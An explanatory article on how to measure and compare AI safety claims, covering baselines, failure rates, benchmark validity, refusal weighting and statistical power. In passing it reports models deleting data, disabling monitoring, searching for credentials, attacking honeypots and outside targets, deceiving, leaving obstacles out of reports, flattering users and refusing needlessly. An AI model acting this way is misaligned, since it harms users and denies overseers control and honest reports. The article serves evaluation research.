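# Quantitative Baselines for Showing Safety Improvements in AI Development

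## What counts as a safety improvement, and compared with what?

A quantitative baseline in AI safety is a result that developers, regulators or researchers compare with a new measurement of how safely an AI system behaves. The measurement might be the share of conversations in which a chatbot gives dangerous advice, or the number of times a software agent (a model that can run commands and operate other programs by itself) deletes files without permission. Such a number means little without a baseline, because one failure in a thousand conversations could be a serious problem for one product and a large improvement for another. Developers publish many of these comparisons, mostly in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model.

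OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. The result may well be good news, but to judge it, a reader has to know what the flags counted, how bad the behaviour was, how many chances each model had to misbehave, and whether Sol is the right comparison.

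### The parts of the claim

A metric is the quantity chosen for measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 past tasks that the company's staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn and had both models generate that turn again, while another language model simulated the software tools' responses. An automated monitor then graded each turn from 0 to 4, relying on the model's written reasoning. The metric is therefore the number of flags from the monitor, which is only an indirect measure of actual damage.

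The failure rate is the share of tasks or conversations in which a system does a defined wrong thing. Sol drew 73 flags at level 3 or above, or 0.135% of tasks, and Astra drew 34, or 0.063%. That is a fall of 53%, or about 7 tasks in every 10,000. Both figures are correct, but headlines will nearly always use the percentage.

Severity is how bad a failure is when it happens. Level 3 on OpenAI's scale covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4, which covers actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan, did not come up for either model. The monitor put level 1 or 2 flags on 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's, so Astra's rate was 30% lower. However, it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials (passwords and access keys).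 The same simulation therefore supports "half as often", "30% less often" and "more often", depending on which behaviour is counted. The figure OpenAI advertised does concern the failures that most people would care about most.

Exposure is how often a system meets the situation in which it could fail, and it is the denominator of any failure rate in real use. The simulation handles exposure well because both models faced the same tasks. In live use their tasks would differ, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models. Even the same task can expose two models to different numbers of chances to fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. An agent that works on a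 problem for ten hours could have a higher failure rate per task, but a lower rate per hour, than one that gives up after ten minutes. Someone who delegates whole tasks would probably want the rate per task.

The tasks also came from OpenAI's engineers. The company treats the result as a signal about risk within the company, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers. The phrase "half as many" leaves out this qualification.

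### Six baselines

Six kinds of baseline are in common use, including an earlier model. A result against one baseline often doesn't establish the result against another.

| Baseline | Question that the comparison helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The previous model | Should someone who switches from the old model to the new one expect fewer failures? |
| The same model without the safety measure | Did this particular measure make the difference? |
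| People working without AI | Does the system add harm to what people would do, or could do, anyway? |
| Human performers of the same task | Is it safer to give the task to the system than to a person? |
| A historical trend | Has the harm left the path that it was already on? |
| A fixed limit | Is the system safe enough, whatever the alternatives? |

Developers compare a new model with the previous one because they always have one. This comparison can overstate improvement. OpenAI built one fixed set of attack prompts for Astra using automated attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models, and it notes that lower scores for the older models were to be expected. A test built from one model's known weaknesses will make almost any successor look better, even one with different weaknesses. The comparison can also hide a problem when scores stay the same. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary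 on the system card for two later models, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. The blogger takes the similar scores as a sign of falling behind, arguing that tests grow more misleading, and the challenge harder, as models advance. That is more a forecast than a measurement, but a comparison with last year's model doesn't account for the more dangerous work the new model may be doing.

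An evaluator can test whether a safety measure works by running the same model with and without it. OpenAI did this with a confirmation policy, written instructions that tell an agent when to stop and ask for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, Sol produced a misaligned outcome in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. Astra's rate was already 3.4% without the policy and fell only to 3.0% with it. Astra's rate is therefore lower than Sol's by a factor of 5.5 when neither model has the policy and by a factor of 2.7 when both do. Users get the policy by default, so the factor of 2.7 is the relevant comparison for ordinary users.

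One baseline is what people can do without AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes uplift studies, in which testers attempt a task with and without access to a model to see whether it gives them meaningful help towards something harmful. The results can be noisy because participants differ. In one study of planning for biological attacks, according to CSET, differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was. A broader baseline is society before an AI system is introduced. *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, a document from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), judges purely technical tests inadequate for measuring any increase in harm over the "pre-AI-system status quo". It recommends measuring conditions before a system goes into use and then looking for added harm afterwards.

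When a system takes over a job from people, its error rate needs to be compared with theirs. If an insurer's AI agent pays the wrong person in 3 out of 1,000 claims, that is an argument for the agent only if clerks would make the same mistake more often on the same claims. OpenAI's figures for simulated office work compare four models but include no office workers, so an employer can't tell from Astra's 3.0% whether handing over the work would raise or lower the number of errors. Comparing that figure with an ordinary error rate for staff wouldn't settle the question either, because OpenAI deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong.

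Comparing results with a historical trend guards against taking credit for a change that was already happening. If fraud complaints at a bank have fallen by 5% a year for a decade, and they fall by 5% in the year after the bank installs an AI system, that is an improvement on the previous year but not on the trend. The count must also measure the same thing each year, which is difficult to achieve with records about AI. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, labels the launch of Astra an "incident or hazard", although nobody had reported harm from it. A count that includes such entries could rise because companies launched more products that year.

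A model can also be judged against a fixed limit, without comparing it with other models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, has a level called Critical for cybersecurity. Astra met it because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards, regardless of how Sol would have scored. A fixed limit can also stop a release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that this model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority. The first finding uses the previous model as the baseline and the second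 uses a fixed limit. The two kinds of baseline can give different results, since a model can meet a limit despite being worse than its predecessor, or miss it despite being better. Jain gave no number for the bar, so her judgement is hard for outsiders to check.

### Safer per use, more failures in total

Suppose a system fails 4 times in every 10,000 uses and people use it 100 million times a year. It produces 40,000 failures a year. If the developer then halves the failure rate to 2 in 10,000 while use grows to 300 million, the number of failures still rises by half, to 60,000.

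Total failures are the rate multiplied by the exposure, so if the rate halves, the total still rises once use more than doubles. At 300 million uses, the developer would have needed a rate of about 1.3 in 10,000 to hold the total at 40,000. Similarly, if Astra's rate of serious flags held in real use and the tasks stayed similar, its total would pass Sol's once people gave Astra a little over twice as many tasks as Sol.

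The system here is safer for someone deciding whether to use it tomorrow, because their own risk has halved, but not for a hospital or regulator that has to deal with every failure. Both judgments are correct. A developer who publishes only the failure rate gives the user enough information, but the regulator also needs the volume of use to calculate the total number of failures.

The severity of the failures could also change the verdict. If 1 failure in 100 was grave before and 1 in 300 is grave now, grave failures have fallen from 400 to 200 even though the total has risen. The verdict could also depend on the baseline for that total, meaning what people would have done in place of the extra 200 million uses. If they would have done the same tasks by hand and failed 5 times in 10,000, those tasks would have led to 100,000 failures, so the total across people and machines has fallen from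 140,000 to 60,000. If nobody would have attempted the tasks, the extra 20,000 failures add to the harm in the world.

### Why safety is harder to score than capability

Capability claims look simple by comparison. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. One can quarrel with the exam, but a success on it is an event that took place, and a single success shows that the model can do the thing at least once. Safety is mostly a matter of events that do not take place, and a single non-event shows very little. (Many safety scores also rise simply because a model has become more capable.)

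Developers also cannot test a model in every environment it might meet, so each test samples a few. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a honeypot, a tempting target outside the assigned task. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that this result does not establish how Astra would behave elsewhere, and another test in the same system card supports the warning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 samples when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI could not yet tell how much the model's suspicion that the setting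 was a simulation had influenced its behavior.

The ranking of the two models can also flip. Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report based on the news agency AFP, relays an AISI finding that Astra strayed from safety rules more often in testing than Sol or the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI's tests and AISI's can both be sound, in which case "better aligned than Sol" would be true only in some situations, and anyone who repeats the phrase should say which ones.

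People also disagree about what counts as harm. SCAI defines safety as adherence to a system's expected functionality and the avoidance of unacceptable outcomes, with what is acceptable depending on context. Its list of harms includes damage to security and democratic resilience, as well as a gradual increase in loneliness, which no test of single answers would detect. Even within one conversation, a model that refuses every question about drug doses would avoid helping a poisoner but would also fail many nurses who need the information. OpenAI therefore scores both the safe handling of harmful requests and the needless refusal of harmless ones, but how many needless refusals to accept in exchange for safely handling one more harmful request is a value judgement.

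Even so, people in the field did not give up on numbers. Benchmarks, which are shared sets of test questions for comparing models, were widespread in machine learning but still rare in AI safety. One early argument for making safety benchmarks a high priority was that they would let the field track its progress and move money to the research that was working. They would also give researchers a professional reason to work on safety, and give auditors and regulators a basis for rules. According to the same argument, good benchmarks would not arrive quickly enough by default, partly because traits such as honesty and power-seeking needed clearer definitions before anyone could measure them.

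Most benchmarks are static evaluations, in which evaluators run the same test tasks with the same scoring rules on each new model. This makes results comparable. But it also encourages developers to train models for the test, as CSET points out, and a model that saw the questions during training will score too high. OpenAI now treats measurement as a precondition for claiming any progress in alignment.

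### Kinds of evidence

Tests give a model chosen tasks and count its failures. Experiments change one thing, such as a safeguard or people's access to a model, and keep the rest as steady as possible, so that the change probably explains any difference in the outcome. Records of use come from monitoring systems doing real work, but monitors miss some misbehaviour and conditions vary from month to month. Incidents are recorded cases in which a system caused, or nearly caused, harm that nobody intended. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour. Expert judgement is needed to decide how much weight the other evidence deserves. For example, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with three days to test Astra, advised that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence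 about the model's alignment in either direction.

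## Do safety benchmark scores measure safety?

When a company calls a new AI model safer than its last one, it usually means that the new model scored better on a set of safety tests. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges in its recommendations *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that it uses the phrase "safer than its predecessor" in this way. Whether the new model is also less likely to cause harm depends on the tests.

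Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people use it to measure. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, asks what experimenters actually measured and which claims those measurements support.

A benchmark score can support some safety claims better than others. Developers test whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, and the research institute Epoch AI objects in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that these tests arguably miss the physical obstacles to making one. A high score is decent evidence that a model has dangerous knowledge, but much weaker evidence that someone with no laboratory experience could use that knowledge to make a weapon. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding precautions, because the tests made the danger plausible.

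### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score may reflect little more than a model's general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this possibility on dozens of models. The title means presenting capability gains as safety progress, whether or not anyone intends to mislead.

The analysis began with a table of scores, with a row for each language model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medical exam questions and common sense. It rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not count for more than those with tightly bunched scores.

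They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. This combination is called the first principal component. If B is the rescaled table and v the list of weights, the capability score of model i is

capability score of i = B(i,1) × v(1) + B(i,2) × v(2) + … + B(i,12) × v(12).

This single number captures most of the differences between models when some are good at nearly everything and others are bad at nearly everything. It accounted for about 71% of the variance among the 26 chat models in the study. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, one of the larger models, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56. The scores have no unit and only place the models relative to one another.

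In the last step, they ran the same models on safety benchmarks, reversed the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety and capability. The correlation is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both, 0 if the two rankings have no consistent relation, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. A correlation of 0.8 means that someone who knew only how capable the models were could guess their safety ranking fairly well, not that capability makes up 80% of a safety score.

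For comparison, Ren and colleagues point out that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of about 0.82. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
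| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions such as loan approvals | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting human-written prompts designed to get past safeguards | −0.31 |
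| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with capability. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral considerations, but they were also more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. A company could have reported the ETHICS result as progress and left out the sycophancy result without publishing an incorrect number.

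The "around half" figure depends a good deal on which tests are included. GPQA was written for experiments in which people supervise a model whose knowledge exceeds their own, so counting it as a failed measure of safety is a little unfair. The WMDP result was close to guaranteed, because the scoring counts each correct answer against the model and capable models answer more questions correctly.

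BBQ, a test of social bias, is a clearer case. Some of its questions don't contain enough information for an answer, so a model that picks one anyway may be relying on a stereotype. Others supply the missing fact, so the model only has to read carefully. Scores on the ambiguous questions correlated with capability at −0.37, while scores on the answerable ones correlated at 0.77. The benchmark's makers presented the answerable questions as a contrast to the ambiguous ones, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported scores on the answerable questions as a safety result.

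The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Many researchers measure this with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. For a model that always states the same confidence, the score comes to

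Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Only the first term measures calibration. A weak model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A strong model that always gives 95% confidence and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet its score is 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925, which looks far better. Across the chat models, rankings by Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for rankings by a measure built from the first term alone.

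### Is a gain from capability still a gain?

A safety property that improves with capability has still improved. If a more capable model repeats fewer medical myths, patients who use it are better off, whether or not the developer's safety team contributed to the improvement. Ren and colleagues largely accept this. They write that when a benchmark captures a desirable property and correlates strongly with capability, the property will probably improve in more capable models. They advise safety researchers to work on problems that greater capability won't solve.

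The finding doesn't invalidate a comparison with the previous model on the tested property, but it undermines a company's claim to credit for the whole improvement. Suppose a company's old model scored 60 on a truthfulness test and its new one scores 74, while other models as capable as the new one average 70. Users benefit from the full 14-point gain, but only 4 points are evidence that the company did more for truthfulness than its competitors. Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because the competitors' average may reflect their own safety work. To find out what a particular safety measure contributed, the company would have to test the same model with and without it.

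The finding also undermines any inference from a better score to lower overall risk. The models that avoided more misconceptions also contained more information that would help someone build a weapon. A correlation can't show which of these matters more, because that depends on who uses the model and what safeguards are in place.

A correlation between capability and safety scores across models doesn't show that capability caused the safety scores. Companies that can afford to train large models can probably also afford more safety training, and that alone would make the two rankings similar. This can't be the whole explanation for TruthfulQA, at least, because the correlation was still 0.70 among base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants.

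A low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good. Scores assigned at random would measure nothing, yet their correlation with capability would also be near zero.

These results are from 2024, and the correlations may well have changed since. The chat models included Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are now far behind the best systems. Ren and colleagues suspected that some older tests had measured something distinct from capability in earlier models but no longer did. A correlation can also fade because nearly every model gets nearly every question right, so the scores differ too little to rank the models. The researchers recommended that developers recheck safety benchmarks regularly as training methods change, and citing the 2024 figures for a current model skips that check.

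### Known risks, marked pass or fail

Even a benchmark unrelated to capability may cover only a small part of safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only risks that the designers had defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new forms of familiar risks. Five dealt with problems well known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely included in safety tests, such as a model doing worse on data unlike its training data. Two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen.

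Known risks deserve tests, and the scores can give some information about real use. In one study, OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to behave better in production. But a model can do well on every listed risk and fail on one that isn't listed. The 81% figure also needs some caution because it counts every benchmark equally, no matter how widely it is used.

According to Yu and colleagues, 166 of the benchmarks, or 79%, relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that passed or failed. This treats all failures alike, so an insulting joke counts the same as working instructions for a nerve agent. Only 36 benchmarks graded how severe a failure was, and only 14 of those justified their grades by citing earlier research, industry standards or policies on AI use. The other 22 relied on their developers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave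 no reason.

Nobody has shown that halving a model's toxicity score, for example from 0.48 to 0.24, halves the harm to users. A temperature scale has fixed reference points, such as the freezing point of water, but most safety scores have nothing comparable. Yu and colleagues found that only 79 of the 210 benchmarks based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. They classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicating trends rather than as precise measurements.

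The weaknesses extend beyond safety tests. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led review, examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Roughly half tested an abstract quality, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition, and only about half came with reasons to think they measured what they were meant to. Of the 445, 38% reused material from existing benchmarks or exams, which makes it more likely that a model has already seen the answers. Only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models, so some reported wins could be due to chance.

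A vague definition is a particular problem in safety, where a test for "harmlessness" could measure how often a model uses rude language, gives bad medical advice or helps with a burglary. Two developers could both report that their models had become more harmless when they had tested for different behaviors.

### Weighting failures by how often the situation comes up

Yu and colleagues propose a partial remedy for benchmarks that treat rare and common requests alike:

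calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use.

The failure rate is the share of harmful test requests in a category that the model fails to refuse. Prevalence is the share of all real queries that belong to that category. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of how often, per query, the model would produce harmful content of that kind.

The example uses Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalences come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots.

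| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per 1,000 queries | Estimated failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.5 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1.4 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 7.9 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 59.3 | 11,500 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by only about four percentage points, but the estimated number of failures is nearly ten times higher for sexual content because people ask for it much more often.

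As of August 2026, the table in the paper's main text gets these two categories wrong. It lists about 11.5 failures per 1,000 queries for violence and 1.2 for sexual content, but the numbers printed beside those figures give about 1.5 and 9. An appendix has the two refusal rates the other way round, and with those the formula gives 1.2 for violence and 11.5 for sexual content, as in the table above. Most likely, somebody swapped the entries. A reader who trusted the main text would put extra safeguards on violence, when sexual content has the higher failure rate.

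Yu and colleagues note that their weighting leaves the ranking of models unchanged, which is true within a category because the formula multiplies every model's failure rate by the same prevalence. But the ranking can change when the categories are added up. Claude 3 Opus looks slightly safer than Haiku by overall refusal rate, 84.4% against 82.7%, but it refused only 68.8% of the sexual requests. Over the four categories in the table, the formula gives about 20 failures per 1,000 queries for Opus and 13 for Haiku. The comparison is rough because the overall refusal rates also cover other categories, but it shows that a model can raise its benchmark score by improving on rare kinds of requests while getting worse on common ones.

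The formula assumes that a model fails on real requests as often as it fails on test requests of the same category, but a benchmark's prompts may be much harder or easier than what people type. For instance, BBQ includes a question about which of two patients, one slim and one obese, has had healthy habits recently. Yu and colleagues point out that real medical questions involve facts and a clinical setting. Prevalence also varies between products, because a homework helper for children and a tool for novelists will get different requests. The researchers acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and say they are estimating orders of magnitude.

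Frequency isn't risk, either. By the formula alone, Haiku's 11 failures per million on self-harm look trivial beside 11,500 on sexual content, although one of the 11 could cost a life. Requests for help with a biological weapon would probably come last on any list ordered by prevalence. A measure of expected harm therefore has to include severity as well:

expected harm = failure rate × prevalence × severity.

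Yu and colleagues work through an example for copyright, where severity can be measured in dollars. They imagine a service with about 1,000 daily users and 3.65 million queries a year. In their estimate, about 1% of queries are jailbreak attempts, GPT-4 Turbo fails on about 0.6% of copyright jailbreaks, about 0.2% of infringements end in a lawsuit or payment, and a typical award is $31,591. That comes to roughly 220 failures and $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. It also implies a lawsuit or payment about every two years, which seems far too many for such a small service. One reason is that they had no figure for jailbreaks aimed at copyrighted text, so they used the figure for all jailbreaks, which they say probably makes the estimate too high. Such a calculation is useful mostly because it shows each guess, so that others can replace it.

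Their other example concerns American teenagers who ask chatbots for help with their mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for Sol, mainly because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of this use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. This total is more useful to a health official than to a parent choosing between the two chatbots. The researchers did not observe any of this harm, and their estimate depends on several assumptions about how teenagers use chatbots.

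### When refusing is the wrong answer

The weighting formula also counts every refusal as a success and every other response as a failure. Anthropic rejects that assumption in its recommendations. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect refusal rate, but a person in crisis may need a kind reply and directions to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as saying that in such a case "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests and hold back the operational details that would make harm easier.

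Developers can make refusal rates a better, though still incomplete, measure of safety by also counting needless refusals, as OpenAI does. Suppose an updated model refuses 95% of harmful requests, up from 90%, but also refuses 12% of harmless ones, up from 4%. The first change looks like progress on its own, but the model may only have become more likely to refuse requests of any kind.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both. It combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which checks whether refusals hold up against common techniques for bypassing them. This fixes the most obvious fault of a plain refusal rate, but the name "Safety Index" is still broader than what the index measures. For example, a test of which requests a model refuses wouldn't necessarily detect a safety failure such as an agent deleting a customer's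 files without permission.

Counting both errors also doesn't deal with requests for which refusing and complying are both wrong. Somebody has to decide what a good answer to those requests looks like. Anthropic recommends bringing in subject experts, such as psychologists or biologists, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A refusal rate is attractive partly because a computer can calculate it in seconds, whereas involving experts makes tests slower and more expensive to build, and the experts may disagree.

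### One prompt or a whole conversation

Most safety benchmarks, 143 of the 210 that Yu and colleagues counted, send a model one prompt and grade one reply. But people who want harmful help often get it gradually. Kumari describes an example from Anthropic's paper in which a user plans a romance scam but claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks innocent, and the user's intention becomes clear only over the whole conversation.

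Anthropic has another AI model play the user and react to each reply, so the conversation can develop differently every time. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives one inappropriate reply. This rule is sensible if one bad reply is enough to cause harm, but it makes the score depend heavily on the conversation's length. If a model had a 2% chance of going wrong in each reply, independently of the others, it would fail 2% of one-reply conversations and about 18% of ten-reply conversations. A developer that tested a new model with longer conversations than its predecessor could therefore report a decline in safety that never happened, or hide a real decline by using shorter ones.

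The longer format can also change which model looks safest. Cisco, which sells security products, compared 15 commercial models and found that they ranked differently under single-prompt attacks than in longer conversations.

Another language model usually grades these conversations. Kumari reports Anthropic's warnings that such judges may overlook harmful information, give longer answers higher scores and favour models from their own company. A judge may, for example, pass a reply because it contains a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. The bias towards length is especially a problem when a developer compares two generations of a model, because the new model could score as safer just by writing more. Anthropic recommends checking automated judges against human experts. Yu and colleagues did so for their test on teenagers' mental health, and the automated judge gave exactly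 the expert's rating on 77% of 30 sampled replies. They thought most of the disagreements came from the expert picking up implied meanings, which matter a lot when responding to a troubled teenager.

### Grades that depend on another system

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades an AI system by comparing its violations (responses that break the benchmark's rules on harmful content) with those of a reference system. The designers therefore don't have to specify an acceptable number of violations in absolute terms, and a grade is easier for a buyer to understand than a percentage. But because the grade depends on the reference system, it can change even if the graded system stays the same.

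Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system earns a high grade if its violation rate is less than half the reference's. The reference violates the rules in 4% of its responses and a company's chatbot does so in 1.5%. The ratio is 0.375, so the chatbot gets the high grade. The organisers then switch to a new reference that violates the rules in only 2% of its responses. The ratio rises to 0.75 and the chatbot loses its high grade, although its own violation rate is still 1.5%.

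Keeping the old reference forever would avoid this, but as the industry improved, almost every system would end up in the top grade, and buyers could no longer use the grades to choose between them. Changing the reference can also make the company's next chatbot look worse than it is. If its violation rate is 1.2%, down from its predecessor's 1.5%, it has improved by a fifth, but its ratio to the new reference is 0.6, so it misses the grade its predecessor once held.

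A buyer comparing grades from different years would need to know which reference each grade was based on. The simplest safeguard is to publish the violation rate with each grade and regrade older systems whenever the reference changes. The violation rate still depends on the kind of conversation tested. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* lists AILuminate among the benchmarks that Cisco criticised for relying on single prompts, so a good AILuminate grade would be poor evidence of how a system responds to a user who keeps asking.

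## How much testing does a claimed improvement need?

A developer sees only the violations in the conversations it tests. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in a chatbot's violation rate from 1.5% to 1.2%, it would need to test about 23,000 conversations with each version. This figure comes from standard statistical methods, which AI testers have often not used.

### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one draw to the next. For a failure rate p on n independent tasks,

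standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

95% confidence interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error.

If someone repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

Suppose an old model fails 20 of 1,000 tasks and a new one fails 10. The old model's rate is 2%, with an interval from 1.1% to 2.9%, and the new model's is 1%, with an interval from 0.4% to 1.6%. To compare them, the developer needs an interval for the difference, which uses

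standard error of the difference = √(SE_old² + SE_new²).

This comes to 0.54 percentage points, so the interval runs from a rise of 0.06 points in the failure rate to a fall of 2.06. The new model failed half as often, but the result is still barely compatible with no improvement.

OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol holds up better. On 54,218 tasks each, Sol drew 73 serious flags and Astra drew 34. The interval for the fall is about 3.5 to 10.9 flags per 10,000 tasks, so chance alone is a poor explanation for it. The size of the improvement is less certain than "roughly half" suggests, because a similar interval based on the ratio of the two rates runs from a 30% reduction to a 69% reduction. Both intervals assume that the tasks are independent, and tasks from the same group of engineers may not be.

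### Choosing the number of tasks

Before running a test, a developer can work out whether it is large enough. This means choosing two error rates. A 5% two-sided test accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference, in either direction, when there is none. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and 80% is a common target. With one answer per task and different tasks for each model, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

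n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a fall from 2% to 1%, this gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 tasks per model. The test with 1,000 tasks had only about a 45% chance of detecting the same fall.

| True change in failure rate | Tasks needed per model |
|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 200 |
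| 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | 23,500 |
| 0.02% to 0.01% | 235,000 |

Detecting a halving of the failure rate takes roughly 40 to 50 failures from the old model, however common failures are. The rarer they are, the more tasks it takes to collect that many. This is one reason to write tasks that provoke failure, although the resulting rate is a poor estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

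Small tests can also miss that a new model is worse than the old one, because they have little statistical power and will usually find no significant difference. To support a claim that the new model is no worse, the developer should show that the interval excludes any increase large enough to matter.

### Running one scenario many times

Running a test scenario again adds less information than running a new one, because an agent that deletes a database in one run is more likely to do so in another run of the same scenario. Evaluators may still rerun scenarios, because writing a realistic one can take days, while rerunning it takes only computer time. If they run 100 scenarios 20 times each, the 2,000 results give less information than 2,000 different scenarios run once each would.

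Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If ρ is 0, the runs are as good as independent. If it is 1, every run of a scenario ends the same way. With 20 runs and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 2,000 runs carry the information of about 300 independent ones. A failure rate of 2% would have an interval of about 0.4% to 3.6%, while the ordinary formula would give 1.4% to 2.6%. More repetition hardly helps, because 100 scenarios with this correlation can never be worth more than 100 / 0.3, or about 333, independent runs.

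The correlation varies widely from test to test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it at 0.74 for maths problems generated from shared templates and 0.037 for coding tasks grouped by software project. The standard deviation of the maths score across repeated draws was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so in the second it contained the true score only 51% of the time. For the coding test, the published results of ten earlier systems were usually enough to plan a test of a typical new one. Both tests measure capability, so a developer would have to measure the correlation for its own safety scenarios.

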